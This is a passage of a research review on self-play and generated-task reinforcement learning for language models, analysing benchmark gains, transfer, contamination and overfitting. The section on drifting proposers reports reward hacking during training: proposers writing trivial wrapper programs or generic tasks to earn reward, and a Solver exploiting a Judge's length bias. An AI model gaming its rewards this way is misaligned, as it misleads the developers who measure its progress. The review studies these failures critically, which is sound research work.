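The same starting level distorts another comparison in the paper. Zhao and colleagues report that six other models trained on code gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics, compared with 10.9 and 15.2 for their own. Four of the six started from the Instruct version, which had little room to improve. The two that started from the coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. The fair comparison is therefore 15.2 points against about 4, which still shows much better transfer to mathematics from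 self-play.

Random rewards can also raise the mathematics scores of Qwen models, and the study has no random-reward control. There is some indirect evidence that self-play did more than random rewards would have. Across the four Qwen models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, it added 14 correct answers out of 120 on AIME 2024 and 16 out of 120 on AIME 2025. Random rewards did little for Qwen on AIME 2025, which is also too recent for these models to have memorised. Memorisation therefore can't explain the AIME 2025 gain, although a better answer format still could.

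After training on code, the general 7B and 14B models both improved on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, but did worse on HumanEval+, where the 7B model fell from 73.2% to 71.3% and the 14B model from 78.0% to 70.7%.

Benchmarks influenced the design, although the training data contained no benchmark items. The team tried a fourth kind of task, predicting which error a program would raise, and dropped it partly because "downstream performance" did not noticeably change. The team also plotted benchmark scores during the 500 training steps, but does not seem to state a rule for choosing the checkpoint used for the final scores.

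### Majority votes instead of an interpreter

An interpreter is useful only for tasks that a program can express. For arithmetic and algebra, *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote to judge answers. The proposer writes questions from a one-paragraph prompt that names a topic, and the solver answers each question four times. The most common answer counts as correct, and every attempt that matches it gets a reward of 1. The proposer gets a reward of 1 unless all four answers agree or all four differ.

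Testing a program is easier than writing one, so the proposer writes five tests with each programming problem. The solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes.

| | Before | Self-play | Self-play, rewarding format only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 60.0% | 55.3% |
| Codeforces problems | 32.0% | 39.1% | – |

The last column is a control in which the solver was rewarded for putting an answer in the right format, whatever the answer was. On linear equations, this reward alone produced 11 of the 16 points gained. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gains in reasoning are genuine. The evidence is convincing for multiplication, where voting added 12 points beyond the format control on 4,096 test problems. It is much weaker for linear equations, where the remaining 5 points were measured on only 100 questions.

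The reported test accuracy is also the best reached at any point in 100 training steps, averaged over three runs. This inflates the trained model's score, though the format control had the same advantage. The prompts closely match the tests. The algebra prompt asks for word problems with linear equations in up to two variables, and the test consists of linear equations. No test items were used in training, but the model still practiced the benchmark's type of task.

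The gains extend beyond Qwen, at least for programming. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the Codeforces problems rose from 23.1% to 38.2%, a larger improvement than Qwen's.

Majority voting can reward a mistake that many of a model's attempts share. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. The wrong answer usually wins the vote, and training then makes it more common, which increases its lead in the next vote. Voting can therefore improve the model only on questions where its most common answer is already right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their samples contain a likely example. After 20 steps, the proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver worked out the division as about 3.69, dropped the fraction and answered 235 instead of 235.69. If most of the other attempts also dropped it, the vote marked 235 as correct.

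R-Zero (Huang et al., 2025) also relies on votes. According to *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), one copy of a model writes problems at the edge of what a second copy can solve, and agreement among the second copy's answers replaces an outside check.

### Documents, rubrics and the rules of a game

If the same model writes the questions, the answer key and the solutions, the key can't contain information the model lacks. *SPICE* (2025) avoids this limit by showing the model a web document while it writes a question and hiding the document while it answers. The key can then include information from the document that is new to the model when it answers. The method is still limited to short answers that a program can compare.

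*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to tasks with no single right answer, such as summaries and plans. Its Challenger writes a task from a Wikipedia article, and its Solver has to search for information to answer it. A frozen copy of the starting model acts as the Judge. It reads the article, writes a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer) and marks each criterion as met or not. The Solver's score is mainly the share of criteria its answer meets. In each of three training rounds, the Challenger trained first and then the Solver.

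The table gives average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks and seven benchmarks of short factual questions. The training tasks included no equivalent of the short factual questions. The last column gives scores for a version of each model trained on about 9,000 curated prompts instead of generated tasks.

| | Before | After round 1 | After round 3 | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-ended tasks** | | | | |
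| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| **Short factual questions** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9 | 52.4 | 59.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.0 | 58.1 | 61.8 | 60.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 40.0 | 42.9 | 49.2 | 48.6 |

Qwen2.5-7B made the largest gains, 10.4 points on the open-ended benchmarks and 13.8 on the factual ones. Kwan and colleagues report the last checkpoint of every round, so they did not choose checkpoints by test score. They also scored the benchmarks with a different model from the Judge used in training, which avoids a weakness of AC/DC.

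Part of the gain probably comes from familiarity with the search tool. Kwan and colleagues note that the models had learned the format for searching in several steps only by the end of round 1, so they start one of their analyses there. The gain from rounds 2 and 3 alone is 2.7 to 3.9 points on the open-ended benchmarks and 3.7 to 7.3 on the factual ones. This is a conservative estimate, since round 1 must have taught some real skill too.

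One experiment tested what improved after round 1 by combining the searches of one Qwen3-8B checkpoint with the answer-writing of another. On HotpotQA, where a question requires linking facts from several places, better searching added 3.6 points and better answer-writing added 0.9. On Natural Questions, where one search is often enough, better searching added 0.6 points and better answer-writing added 2.7.

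Benchmark scores depended more on the model that writes the rubrics than on the model that marks the answers. When Kwan and colleagues varied the size of the marking model from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the average score moved by only 0.7 points. Replacing the 8B rubric writer with a 4B model lowered the score by 2.8 points, while a 32B model raised it by just 0.5. The 4B model's rubrics often left out facts from the article, so any answer on the right topic could satisfy them. The larger models' rubrics required specific dates, sums of money and names. This comparison covers one round of training on one model, but it suggests that writing good rubrics is harder than marking answers with them.

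*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different checker for planning problems such as scheduling. The proposer writes a problem in words together with its mathematical form, and optimisation software computes the best solution to the mathematical form. The solver sees only the words. The software guarantees that its solution to the mathematical form is correct, but it does not check that the words describe the same problem, so a solver that correctly reads a careless description can be marked wrong. Jiang and colleagues report that their system, with no curated data, matches the best methods trained on annotated examples.

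*SPIRAL* (2025) uses the original form of self-play, training language models on zero-sum games, in which one player's win is the other's loss. The rules determine the reward, so nobody has to write questions or an answer key, and the opponent improves along with the model. But games are usually less like the work people want done than programming problems are.

### How hard the tasks should be

Most of these systems reward the proposer for difficulty, but they disagree about how much difficulty is best. Absolute Zero favours tasks that the solver usually fails. SCOPE, like R-Zero, gives the most for a success rate of one half:

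proposer's reward = 1 − 2 · |s − 0.5|

*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes PasoDoble, a system that trains two separate models, a proposer and a solver. The proposer writes both the question and the answer. If the solver almost never produces the proposer's answer, that answer may well be wrong. PasoDoble therefore gives the proposer no reward when the solver's success rate, s, is 20% or less. Above that, the reward is 1.1 − s plus a small bonus for variety. (In SCOPE, s is the average rubric score.)

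| Attempts solved | Absolute Zero | SCOPE and R-Zero | PasoDoble, without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Absolute Zero can safely reward the proposer for very hard tasks because the interpreter guarantees that the answer key is correct. If the key were unreliable, the same formula would reward the proposer for its own mistakes.

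The exact form of the reward may not matter much. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) put the one-half formula into Absolute Zero, and validation accuracy fell by 2%. Training the proposer at all also made a fairly small difference. Absolute Zero's 7B model gained 7.0 points with proposer training and still gained 5.6 when the proposer was not trained. Chen and colleagues' model scored 94.8% on multiplication when the proposer was updated and 93.4% when it was not, a difference within the variation between runs.

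The proposer mattered more in SCOPE, where it is called the Challenger. Qwen3-8B finished at 43.1 on the open-ended benchmarks when the Challenger kept learning, but at 40.5 when it was frozen after the first round. The frozen Challenger's tasks had become too easy, with an average rubric score of 0.71 by round 3, while scores stayed near 0.5 when the Challenger kept learning.

### What changes inside training

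Chae and colleagues examined how Absolute Zero changes a model, using the 3B and 7B coder models. They took 800 deduction tasks from different points in a training run and had the 7B model answer each one eight times, both before and after training. Tasks from later in the run were harder and drew longer answers, so the proposer had learned to raise the difficulty over time, as its reward was designed to encourage. The trained model adjusted the length of its answers to the difficulty more than the untrained one did.

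The outputs also became less varied. Chae and colleagues measured this by entropy, the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens the model writes. Entropy is 1.39 when four next tokens are equally likely, and 0.17 when one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each. It fell during self-play, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it fell less when the model was proposing tasks than when it was solving them. Freezing the proposer slowed the fall in the 3B model. Chae and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary self-play updates the same weights for both roles.

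A model that has learned the right answer should be surer of it, so falling entropy is not bad in itself, but it may also mean that the model has lost solutions it used to find occasionally. On HumanEval+, MBPP+ and AIME, the trained models did better than the untrained ones with few attempts per problem (small k) but worse with many (large k). The gap at large k was not statistically significant, so self-play did not clearly remove any abilities. It did not raise pass@k at large k above the base model's either, so by this measure it mainly made the models more reliable.

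Chae and colleagues add a theoretical argument that self-play can't produce solutions outside the base model's "support", the set of answers to which it gives some probability. Taken literally, this rules out very little, since a language model gives practically every text some tiny probability. The argument is more useful in practice, because a solution that the model never samples can't earn a reward, at least until training on easier tasks makes it more likely. The pass@k curves are better evidence than the argument, but they cover only two small models from one family.

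### Proposers that drift

A proposer learns to earn its reward, which it can sometimes do without writing useful tasks. Zhao and colleagues tried to make tasks harder by requiring each new program f to build on an earlier program g. The model often wrote an f that simply returned g(x), which met the requirement but added nothing. They also found that the proposer's programs were on average slightly more convoluted than the solver's for the same job. In one sample, the Llama model's reasoning before it wrote a task began "Design an absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function". Needless complication makes a program harder to follow, but it is doubtful that practising on such programs helps with anything else.

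SCOPE provides the clearest measurements of the damage. Its Judge rejects tasks that are unrelated to the source article or too vague to search for. Without these checks, the Challenger drifted towards generic tasks that earned middling rubric scores whatever the article was about. Qwen3-8B improved normally for two rounds, but in the third its score fell to 37.4, slightly below the 37.7 it had before any training. The Judge also tended to give long answers higher scores. Without a length penalty, the Solver shortened its reasoning to leave room for longer answers, and the score fell to 32.8, again after two good rounds. With both safeguards, the model reached 43.1.

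Proposers can also get stuck on a few kinds of task. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* found, in experiments with R-Zero, that the proposer stops producing usefully new problems early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving. Measures of diversity based on wording miss this. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls the problem a "diversity illusion" and gives two causes. Systems compare a question only with others in the same batch, so the proposer can cycle through the same types from round to round. They also compare wording instead of the skill a question requires, so a sum about apples and a sum about trains look different even though they exercise the same skill.

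That criticism also applies to Absolute Zero's reassuring figures. Zhao and colleagues found that variety rose during training without being rewarded, but they measured it by how much the programs' code differed and how evenly the answers were spread. PasoDoble's bonus compares the words in two questions.

Researchers have tried several ways to keep tasks varied:

- **Showing the proposer earlier tasks.** Absolute Zero shows it several and asks for something different. With a fixed prompt instead, the 7B model's average fell from 46.8 to 43.8, which makes this one of the most effective choices in the design.
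- **Rewarding novelty.** Zhao and colleagues added rewards for unusual code and surprising answers, in the spirit of novelty search, and saw no significant difference.
- **Writing tasks one at a time.** Chen and colleagues had the model write 6,400 questions in advance, with instructions to vary the difficulty. These were less varied than questions written during training, and the solver learned less from them.
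- **Rewarding structure.** Jiang and colleagues pay the proposer for problems whose constraints interact, and adjust the target as the solver improves. This worked better than a reward based on the solver's success rate.
- **Adding outside text.** PasoDoble gives its proposer passages from a large collection of mathematical writing, which helped models with 1.5 billion parameters or more but not smaller ones. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the proposer a few human-written examples and mixes human tasks into the solver's training.

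Adding outside text improves the tasks but weakens the claim that the training is benchmark-free, because a large collection of mathematical writing may include benchmark problems or close variants of them.

### Gains that stop or reverse

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes a general pattern in which systems such as Absolute Zero, R-Zero and Self-Questioning Language Models improve quickly, then collapse after a few rounds as their proposers drift towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. Another group, Zhang and colleagues, reports that R-Zero's gains level off or even reverse after three rounds, and blames this on training its two models separately.

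This is not true of all these systems. Zhao and colleagues report no such collapse in their main runs. On benchmarks that resemble the training tasks, their 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 steps, though the 3B model had levelled off. Absolute Zero also gives no reward for trivial or unsolvable tasks. SCOPE's average score improved in all three rounds, but three rounds of 20 steps per role are too few to show what happens in the long run.

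PasoDoble kept improving for hundreds of updates, and Qwen3-4B's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.3 to 51.2. A short round of supervised training to teach the answer format had already raised it to 41.5, so self-play accounts for about 10 of those 16 points. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, rose from 11.7 to 12.1.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) suggests that systems without an outside check can stall because the solver has already learned what the generated tasks can teach it. Further training then amounts to self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own outputs. The paper also cites a 2024 finding that during self-improvement, pass@1 can rise while the variety of answers and performance on unfamiliar tasks decline. A developer who tracked only pass@1 on a familiar benchmark would miss these declines and conclude that the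 model was improving.

### Self-play in the four-way comparison

The table groups the main results by the kind of task the model improved on. Figures are gains in percentage points unless otherwise noted.

| | Generated tasks | Benchmark | Fresh variants | Far tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen 7B | Not measured on new tasks | Code: 3.2 and 5.0 | AIME 2025: 2 and 3 more of 30 solved | Mathematics: 10.9 and 15.2 |
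| Self-Questioning Language Models, Qwen 3B | Not measured | Equations: 16.0; Codeforces: 7.1 | Multiplication: 15.7 | Not measured |
| SCOPE, three models | 18 (frozen Challenger, rounds 1 to 3) | Open-ended: 5.4 to 10.4 | Not measured | Creative writing: 3.5 to 5.4 |

Absolute Zero comes closest to evidence of general improvement, since practice on Python puzzles raised scores in contest mathematics. But the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the pass@k results both suggest that much of this gain comes from better use of abilities the models already had. Llama's gain in mathematics was only 3.4 points.

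The results in Self-Questioning Language Models are consistent with the model getting better at a type of task. The multiplication test counts as a test on fresh variants because a program generated its problems at random. The study did not test whether practice at algebra helped with anything else.

It is harder to judge how much SCOPE's tests differ from its training tasks. The factual questions look different, but the models answered them with the same search tool, and several of those benchmarks draw on Wikipedia, as the training tasks did. Creative writing differs more from the training tasks, and all three models improved at it, while training on curated prompts made two of them worse.

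Of these experiments, only the version of SCOPE with a frozen Challenger allows a direct check for overfitting to the task generator. Between rounds 1 and 3, the Solver's average score on that Challenger's tasks rose from 0.53 to 0.71, or 18 points, while its average on the open-ended benchmarks rose by 0.8 points. The two scales differ, but a gap that wide suggests the Solver was mostly getting better at one generator's tasks. When the Challenger kept learning, the benchmark average rose by 3.4 points over the same rounds.

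None of the three studies rewrote existing benchmark questions to see whether the gains survived, and AIME 2025 is a very small substitute for that test. For Absolute Zero, nobody has compared the trained and untrained models on new tasks generated by the proposer after training. The closest measurement uses Chae and colleagues' set of 800 tasks, but those came from the training run, so the trained model may have been trained on them. The missing comparison would be easy to run, because the interpreter can check answers to any number of new tasks without human help.

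## Training on generated puzzles and agent environments

In self-play, the model that proposes tasks changes as it learns, and it can start proposing tasks that earn reward but that the solver learns nothing from. The alternative is to have a program or a separate model generate the tasks in bulk, so that the model in training only has to solve them.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes a large-scale DeepMind experiment in XLand, a simulated 3D space in which a program generates both the landscapes and the multiplayer games. The agents learned by reinforcement learning on a mix of games that kept adjusting to their behaviour. The final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of held-out games, all of which no human could have won either. But the held-out games also came from XLand. In the four-way comparison, this result is a gain on new tasks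 from the same generator, the only column that can't reveal overfitting to the generator. This overfitting is easier to test for in language models, because people have already built hundreds of outside tests for them.

### Puzzles with adjustable difficulty

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 small programs that each generate one type of puzzle and check the answers. Some settings, such as the number of points in a graph, make a puzzle harder, while others, such as the names of the variables, change only its appearance.

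In one experiment, a model learned to spell words backwards. It started with three-letter words and moved on to longer ones whenever it got more than 70% right over 20 training steps. It learned faster than a model that saw words of all lengths from the beginning, and it ended up better even on the longest words.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, applied a similar rule to 400 types of puzzle at once, which they call environments. Each environment has difficulty levels numbered from 0. The model practises on a window of levels, and when it gets at least 90% right on the hardest level in the window, the top of the window moves up by one. Once the window has reached its full width w, the bottom follows:

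lowest level = highest level − w + 1

With a window four levels wide, a model that has just mastered level 6 practises on levels 4 to 7. Each environment has its own window, because level 5 in sorting is unrelated to level 5 in Sudoku. When four models trained on 256 environments at once, the highest levels they had reached after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12.

Training on a fixed range of difficulty did worse. A model that practised sorting or multiplication only at levels 0 and 1 eventually solved every problem it was given. When the range was 0 to 100, the model made most of its attempts on problems far too hard for it.

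These generators can also produce problems that they could not solve. A Sudoku generator fills in a complete grid, blanks out some cells, and needs only the rules to check an answer. An integration generator picks a function and differentiates it, so the derivative is the problem to integrate and the original function is the answer. This gives a reliable answer key without a stronger model as a teacher.

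### From puzzles to mathematics and code

Stojanovski and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on some puzzles from a category and tested it on another puzzle from the same category. Accuracy rose by 11.7 points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithms and 6.3 in arithmetic, but only by 2.0 in what they call cognition. In games it rose from zero to 3.3%, which is fewer than two problems on a set of 50, though they describe this as a sign that training can create entirely new abilities.

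Transfer between categories looked even better. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised algebra scores from 23.8% to 52.9% and geometry scores from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8 points. A few scores fell slightly, including those on ARC puzzles (patterns in coloured grids) after training on algebra or games.

Answer formatting may explain part of the surprisingly large improvement in algebra from training on games. The training reward included a bonus for correct formatting, and the models learned the format almost immediately. The untrained model's 0.8% in geometry looks too low for a model that scores 48.5% on MATH, so it may have been losing points for formatting. The study has no control that rewards format alone, so the size of the real transfer is unclear.

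The tests on outside benchmarks used models trained on algebra, arithmetic and geometry puzzles:

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 77.1 → 77.6 | 45.1 → 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.2 → 76.7 | 48.5 → 58.2 |

Only one of the four gains, Qwen's on MATH, is clearly larger than the sampling error. Shao and colleagues trained a related Qwen model with random rewards and got an even larger gain on a selection of the same problems. The GSM8K prompts contained eight worked examples, while the MATH prompts contained none, so a model that had learned how to present an answer would have gained mainly on MATH.

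RLVE's results are harder to explain away because Zeng and colleagues started from a model that was already heavily trained. ProRL-1.5B-v2 had been through more than 20,000 hours of reinforcement learning on Nvidia H100 chips, using about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, until it stopped improving, so it had presumably learned to format its answers. Another 1,100 hours on the 400 environments raised its average over six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points, compared with 0.49 points from another 3,600 hours on the original problems.

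That comparison somewhat favors the puzzles, since almost any new material might beat problems the model had exhausted. Zeng and colleagues addressed this in a second experiment. They started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had not yet had this kind of training, and compared training on the puzzles with training on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on puzzles scored about 2 points higher on average. It did better on both non-mathematical benchmarks and on most of the mathematical ones, even though DeepMath-103K contains only mathematics.

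This is good evidence that practice on puzzles can improve a model at tasks that look quite different. It is also a gain of a few points, in models with 1.5 billion parameters. And the distance is a little shorter than it looks for code, because Zeng and colleagues adapted many environments from programming competitions, and one of the six benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, consists of competition problems. (In the environments the model has to work out the answer by hand, whereas LiveCodeBench asks for a program.)

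### Simulated workplaces

A puzzle fits in a single prompt, but an agent has to use tools, such as a booking system or a company database, and every action can change the data that later actions use. An agent environment therefore needs data, tools that read and alter it, and a way to check the result.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on the model of the same name, describes how an agent built 1,827 such environments. Given a category such as travel planning, the agent collected data from the internet, stored it in a database and wrote tools for querying it. It wrote a simple task, a program that solved the task using only those tools, and another that checked the solution. It then made the task harder step by step, adding tools when the existing ones were no longer enough. DeepSeek kept 4,417 tasks that its model could solve at least once in 100 attempts.

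One generated task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, both restaurants that day must be rated at least 4.0 stars and cost no more than 350 yuan together. The rules are looser for cheaper hotels. Finding a valid plan takes a long search, but checking one is easy. On a sample of 50 generated tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded 12% of the time and GPT-5-Thinking 62%.

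To test whether this training transfers, DeepSeek took a supervised fine-tuned version of its model and gave it reinforcement learning on these tasks alone. Its scores rose substantially on three outside benchmarks of tool use: MCP-Mark, MCP-Universe and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to tools.) A model given reinforcement learning only on search and coding tasks did not improve on these benchmarks.

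Search and coding also involve tools and many steps, yet practice at them did not carry over to booking systems and databases. The generated tasks therefore probably taught something about working with unfamiliar tools rather than general persistence. However, the three benchmarks involve the same broad kind of work as the training tasks, and the experiment did not cover less similar work.

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. They tried to make the environments more realistic by starting from descriptions of existing tool servers and from companies' product documents. They trained two Qwen3 models. The table gives percentages, with one of the averages recalculated.

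| | Qwen3-8B | Agent-World-8B | Qwen3-14B | Agent-World-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 26.2 | 54.6 | 32.4 | 60.9 |
| BFCL V4 (calling functions) | 40.4 | 51.4 | 41.0 | 55.8 |
| MCP-Mark | 2.4 | 8.9 | 3.4 | 13.3 |

The paper reports scores of 61.8 and 65.4 on τ²-Bench for the two trained models. Those figures match the averages of the retail and telecom parts alone. Both models did worse on the airline part, which the untrained models' averages include. With all three parts counted, the trained 8B model is still far ahead of the best rival of its size, which scored 38.5.

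The main comparison doesn't separate the effect of practice on generated tasks from the effect of copying a better model. Before reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks, the Qwen models were trained to imitate 40,000 worked solutions by a version of ByteDance's Doubao model, which could account for a large part of the gains. The gains were also uneven. On BFCL, the 8B model's score rose from 7.0% to 47.0% on web search but fell from 90.2% to 83.3% on one section of simple function calls.

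Dong and colleagues also tested the 8B model on 17 benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, search and programming, and on three tests of AI assistants. It beat the original Qwen3-8B on most of them without being tuned for them. On Claw-Eval, one of the assistant tests, it scored 30.5%, compared with 25.6% for the original. Here too, the model improved on distant tasks, but the gains are much smaller than those on τ²-Bench, and their source is ambiguous in the same way.

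The largest model in *QUEST* (2026), trained entirely on synthetic research tasks, had the best overall results among recent open-weight research agents on eight benchmarks. Its training combined further pretraining, imitation and reinforcement learning, so here too the ranking shows that the combination works but gives little evidence of how much each part contributed.

### The cost of faulty tasks

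Zeng and colleagues wrote their 400 environments by hand because the leading models they tried wrote ambiguous instructions and checking programs that couldn't handle unexpected answers. Builders of agent environments instead let models write nearly everything and then filter the results. Dong and colleagues keep a tool if it passes more than half of its own tests, and a task if an agent solves it consistently in at least two of five attempts.

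*CoEvolve* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens without such a filter. Its system trains an agent in the environment of an existing benchmark and looks for signs of weakness, such as tasks the agent used to solve but now fails. A larger model explores the environment around those weak spots and writes new tasks with solutions. An agent then tries each solution in the environment, and the system drops tasks that don't work. The table shows the success rate of Qwen3-4B on BFCL and on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and music.

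| Training of Qwen3-4B | BFCL | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 16.7 |
| Fixed set of generated tasks | 58.0 | 28.6 |
| New tasks aimed at weaknesses, with validation | 63.0 | 35.7 |
| New tasks aimed at weaknesses, without validation | 58.5 | 27.4 |

Without validation of the new tasks, the agent did only about as well as one trained on the original fixed set, apparently because the broken tasks cancelled the benefit of the good ones.

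### Environments modelled on evaluations

Benchmarks are an obvious source of ideas for people building training environments. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed this possibility in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2025 as *Ilya Sutskever*. He had heard that every AI company has teams producing new environments for reinforcement learning. He suspects that these teams "take inspiration from the evals", often unintentionally, because they want good scores on release day. If models also generalise poorly, he argued, this could explain why they do so well on tests but, in real use, fix one bug by bringing back another.

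Sutskever uses an analogy of two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks current models are like the first.

Sutskever offered this as a guess, based partly on hearsay, and the leading companies don't publish their environments. But published research contains clear examples of the practice. In *EvoMCP*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2026) run a model on three tool-use benchmarks, analyse where it fails, generate training tasks around those failures and test the retrained model on the same benchmark tasks. After three rounds, Qwen3.6-27B had gained 16.5 points on Toolathlon, 10.2 on MCPMark and 12.6 on MCP-Atlas. The model also learned from a stronger teacher's solutions, so it may well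 have become a better agent. But we can't tell from these scores, because all three benchmarks guided the training. Leaving one benchmark out of the feedback would have been a simple test.

Yang and colleagues found some evidence against the simplest version of Sutskever's worry. They grouped their generated BFCL tasks by similarity to the benchmark's validation tasks, which they also used to report scores, and trained on each group. If the gains came from imitating the test, the most similar tasks should have helped most. Instead, training on the high- and low-similarity groups gave 56.5% each, the medium group 59.0% and a mixture 63.0%. The scores are all multiples of half a point, which implies 200 test tasks and a standard error of about 3.5 points for each score, so the ranking of the groups is weak evidence. Still, the results don't fit well with the idea that close resemblance produced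 most of the gain.

However, all of these tasks ran in BFCL's own environment with the same tools as the test, so a task could be worded differently and still exercise exactly the same tools. In another experiment, some skill transferred between environments, but training in the test's own environment helped much more. Training in AppWorld raised the BFCL score from 26.5% to 45.0%, about half of the gain from training in BFCL itself. Training in BFCL raised the AppWorld score only from 16.7% to 19.0%, compared with 35.7% for training in AppWorld.

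*BenchEvolver* (2026) creates new problems from an existing benchmark. It takes a programming problem that models already solve, changes the reference solution so that the old method no longer works, and then writes a problem statement and tests to match. Starting from the solution seems to prevent many mistakes. An AI reviewer judged 97.7% of the accepted problems valid, compared with 79.3% when the same model began with the statement. The new problems run in the original benchmark's testing software, so they can serve as a harder test or as training data.

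Used as a test, the descendant problems separate the leading models again. GPT-5.5 solved 97.1% of the original hard problems from LiveCodeBench and 62.3% of their descendants. The new problems are harder by design, so this drop doesn't measure overfitting. More interestingly, DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Qwen-3.7-Max on the originals, 83.7% to 74.4%, but lost on the descendants, 23.2% to 58.6%. DeepSeek's model may have been tuned more closely to the older problems, or it may think for longer and have run out of time more often, since every request had a ten-minute limit.

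gpt-oss-20b created the evolved problems by writing harder versions of problems it could already solve, and was then trained on them. The table shows the percentage solved by the best checkpoint, averaged over two runs.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench v6, hard | LiveCodeBench-Pro, easy | Problems evolved by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 64.6 | 30.5 |
| 880 original problems | 45.1 | 70.8 | 33.7 |
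| 586 evolved problems | 47.6 | 71.8 | 38.2 |
| Both | 48.7 | 72.9 | 37.3 |

Training on the evolved problems raised scores on the two public tests by 1 to 3 points more than training on the originals did, and by more on the test made by the same evolutionary method. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score inflates the results for all the trained models. The tests are also small, with 80, 96 and 35 problems, so the extra 4.5 points in the last column amount to fewer than two problems.

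Even if the gains are real, the training still depends on the benchmark, because its problems descend from earlier releases. The experiment therefore shows only skill at a type of task. That is fine if the developer wants a better competitive programmer, but it makes the model a more thoroughly prepared version of Sutskever's first student. A developer who trains on problems from this method also can't use other problems from it as an independent test.

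### Variety and number

Patel saw two ways to respond to Sutskever's complaint: to keep widening the range of environments until it covers everything people want, or to find a learning method that gets more out of each environment. Most of the available evidence concerns the first.

Zeng and colleagues separated the effect of task variety from the effect of the number of tasks. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, using the same training procedure each time, and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. All four models did better when trained on more environments. Since a single environment can generate as many different problems as anyone wants, the models trained on fewer environments were limited by the variety of their problems rather than the number.

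This could be because a model trained on hundreds of kinds of puzzle has to learn more general methods, or because a larger collection is more likely to contain a close relative of each test puzzle. If the 400 environments fell into 40 families of ten, a random training set of 4 environments would contain a relative of any given test environment about 9% of the time, a set of 16 about 31%, and a set of 256 almost always. Variety would then help by making the training puzzles more likely to resemble the test puzzles, much as Patel's first option suggests. Running the same comparison on the outside benchmarks would help distinguish the two explanations, but Zeng and colleagues used only the full set of 400 for those.

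Agent environments show a similar pattern. As Dong and colleagues went from no environments to nearly 2,000, the 8B model's average on four parts of their benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The biggest jumps came between 10 and 500 environments, and the curve then flattened. Web search alone accounted for half of the total rise. The 18.4% is also the original Qwen3-8B's average, so the rise includes any gain from imitating Doubao's solutions. More environments may also have meant more tasks, so this experiment separates the effect of variety from that of the number of tasks less cleanly than RLVE does.

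The number of environments is a crude measure of variety, since two hundred booking systems may all require the same few skills. For *BenchEvolver*, six experienced competitive programmers instead listed the algorithms and data structures that each problem required. The original problems involved 19 categories, with simple search and simulation making up a third of all mentions, and the evolved problems involved 30. The greater variety may be why gpt-oss-20b improved more from training on 586 evolved problems than on 880 originals, but the evolved problems were also harder, and the model could already solve many of the originals every time.

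The variety of a generator's tasks is limited by what its author thinks of, so several recent systems draw on outside material. *Agent-R²* (2026) searches the web for descriptions of office work and builds tasks around real files found there, whereas earlier systems had models invent the files. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) uses public tools, scientific documents and software projects, and for coding tasks it also uses patterns in anonymised logs of how people use language models. Such logs are an attractive alternative to benchmarks as a source of ideas because they record what people want done, but they will miss tasks that people don't yet try with today's models.
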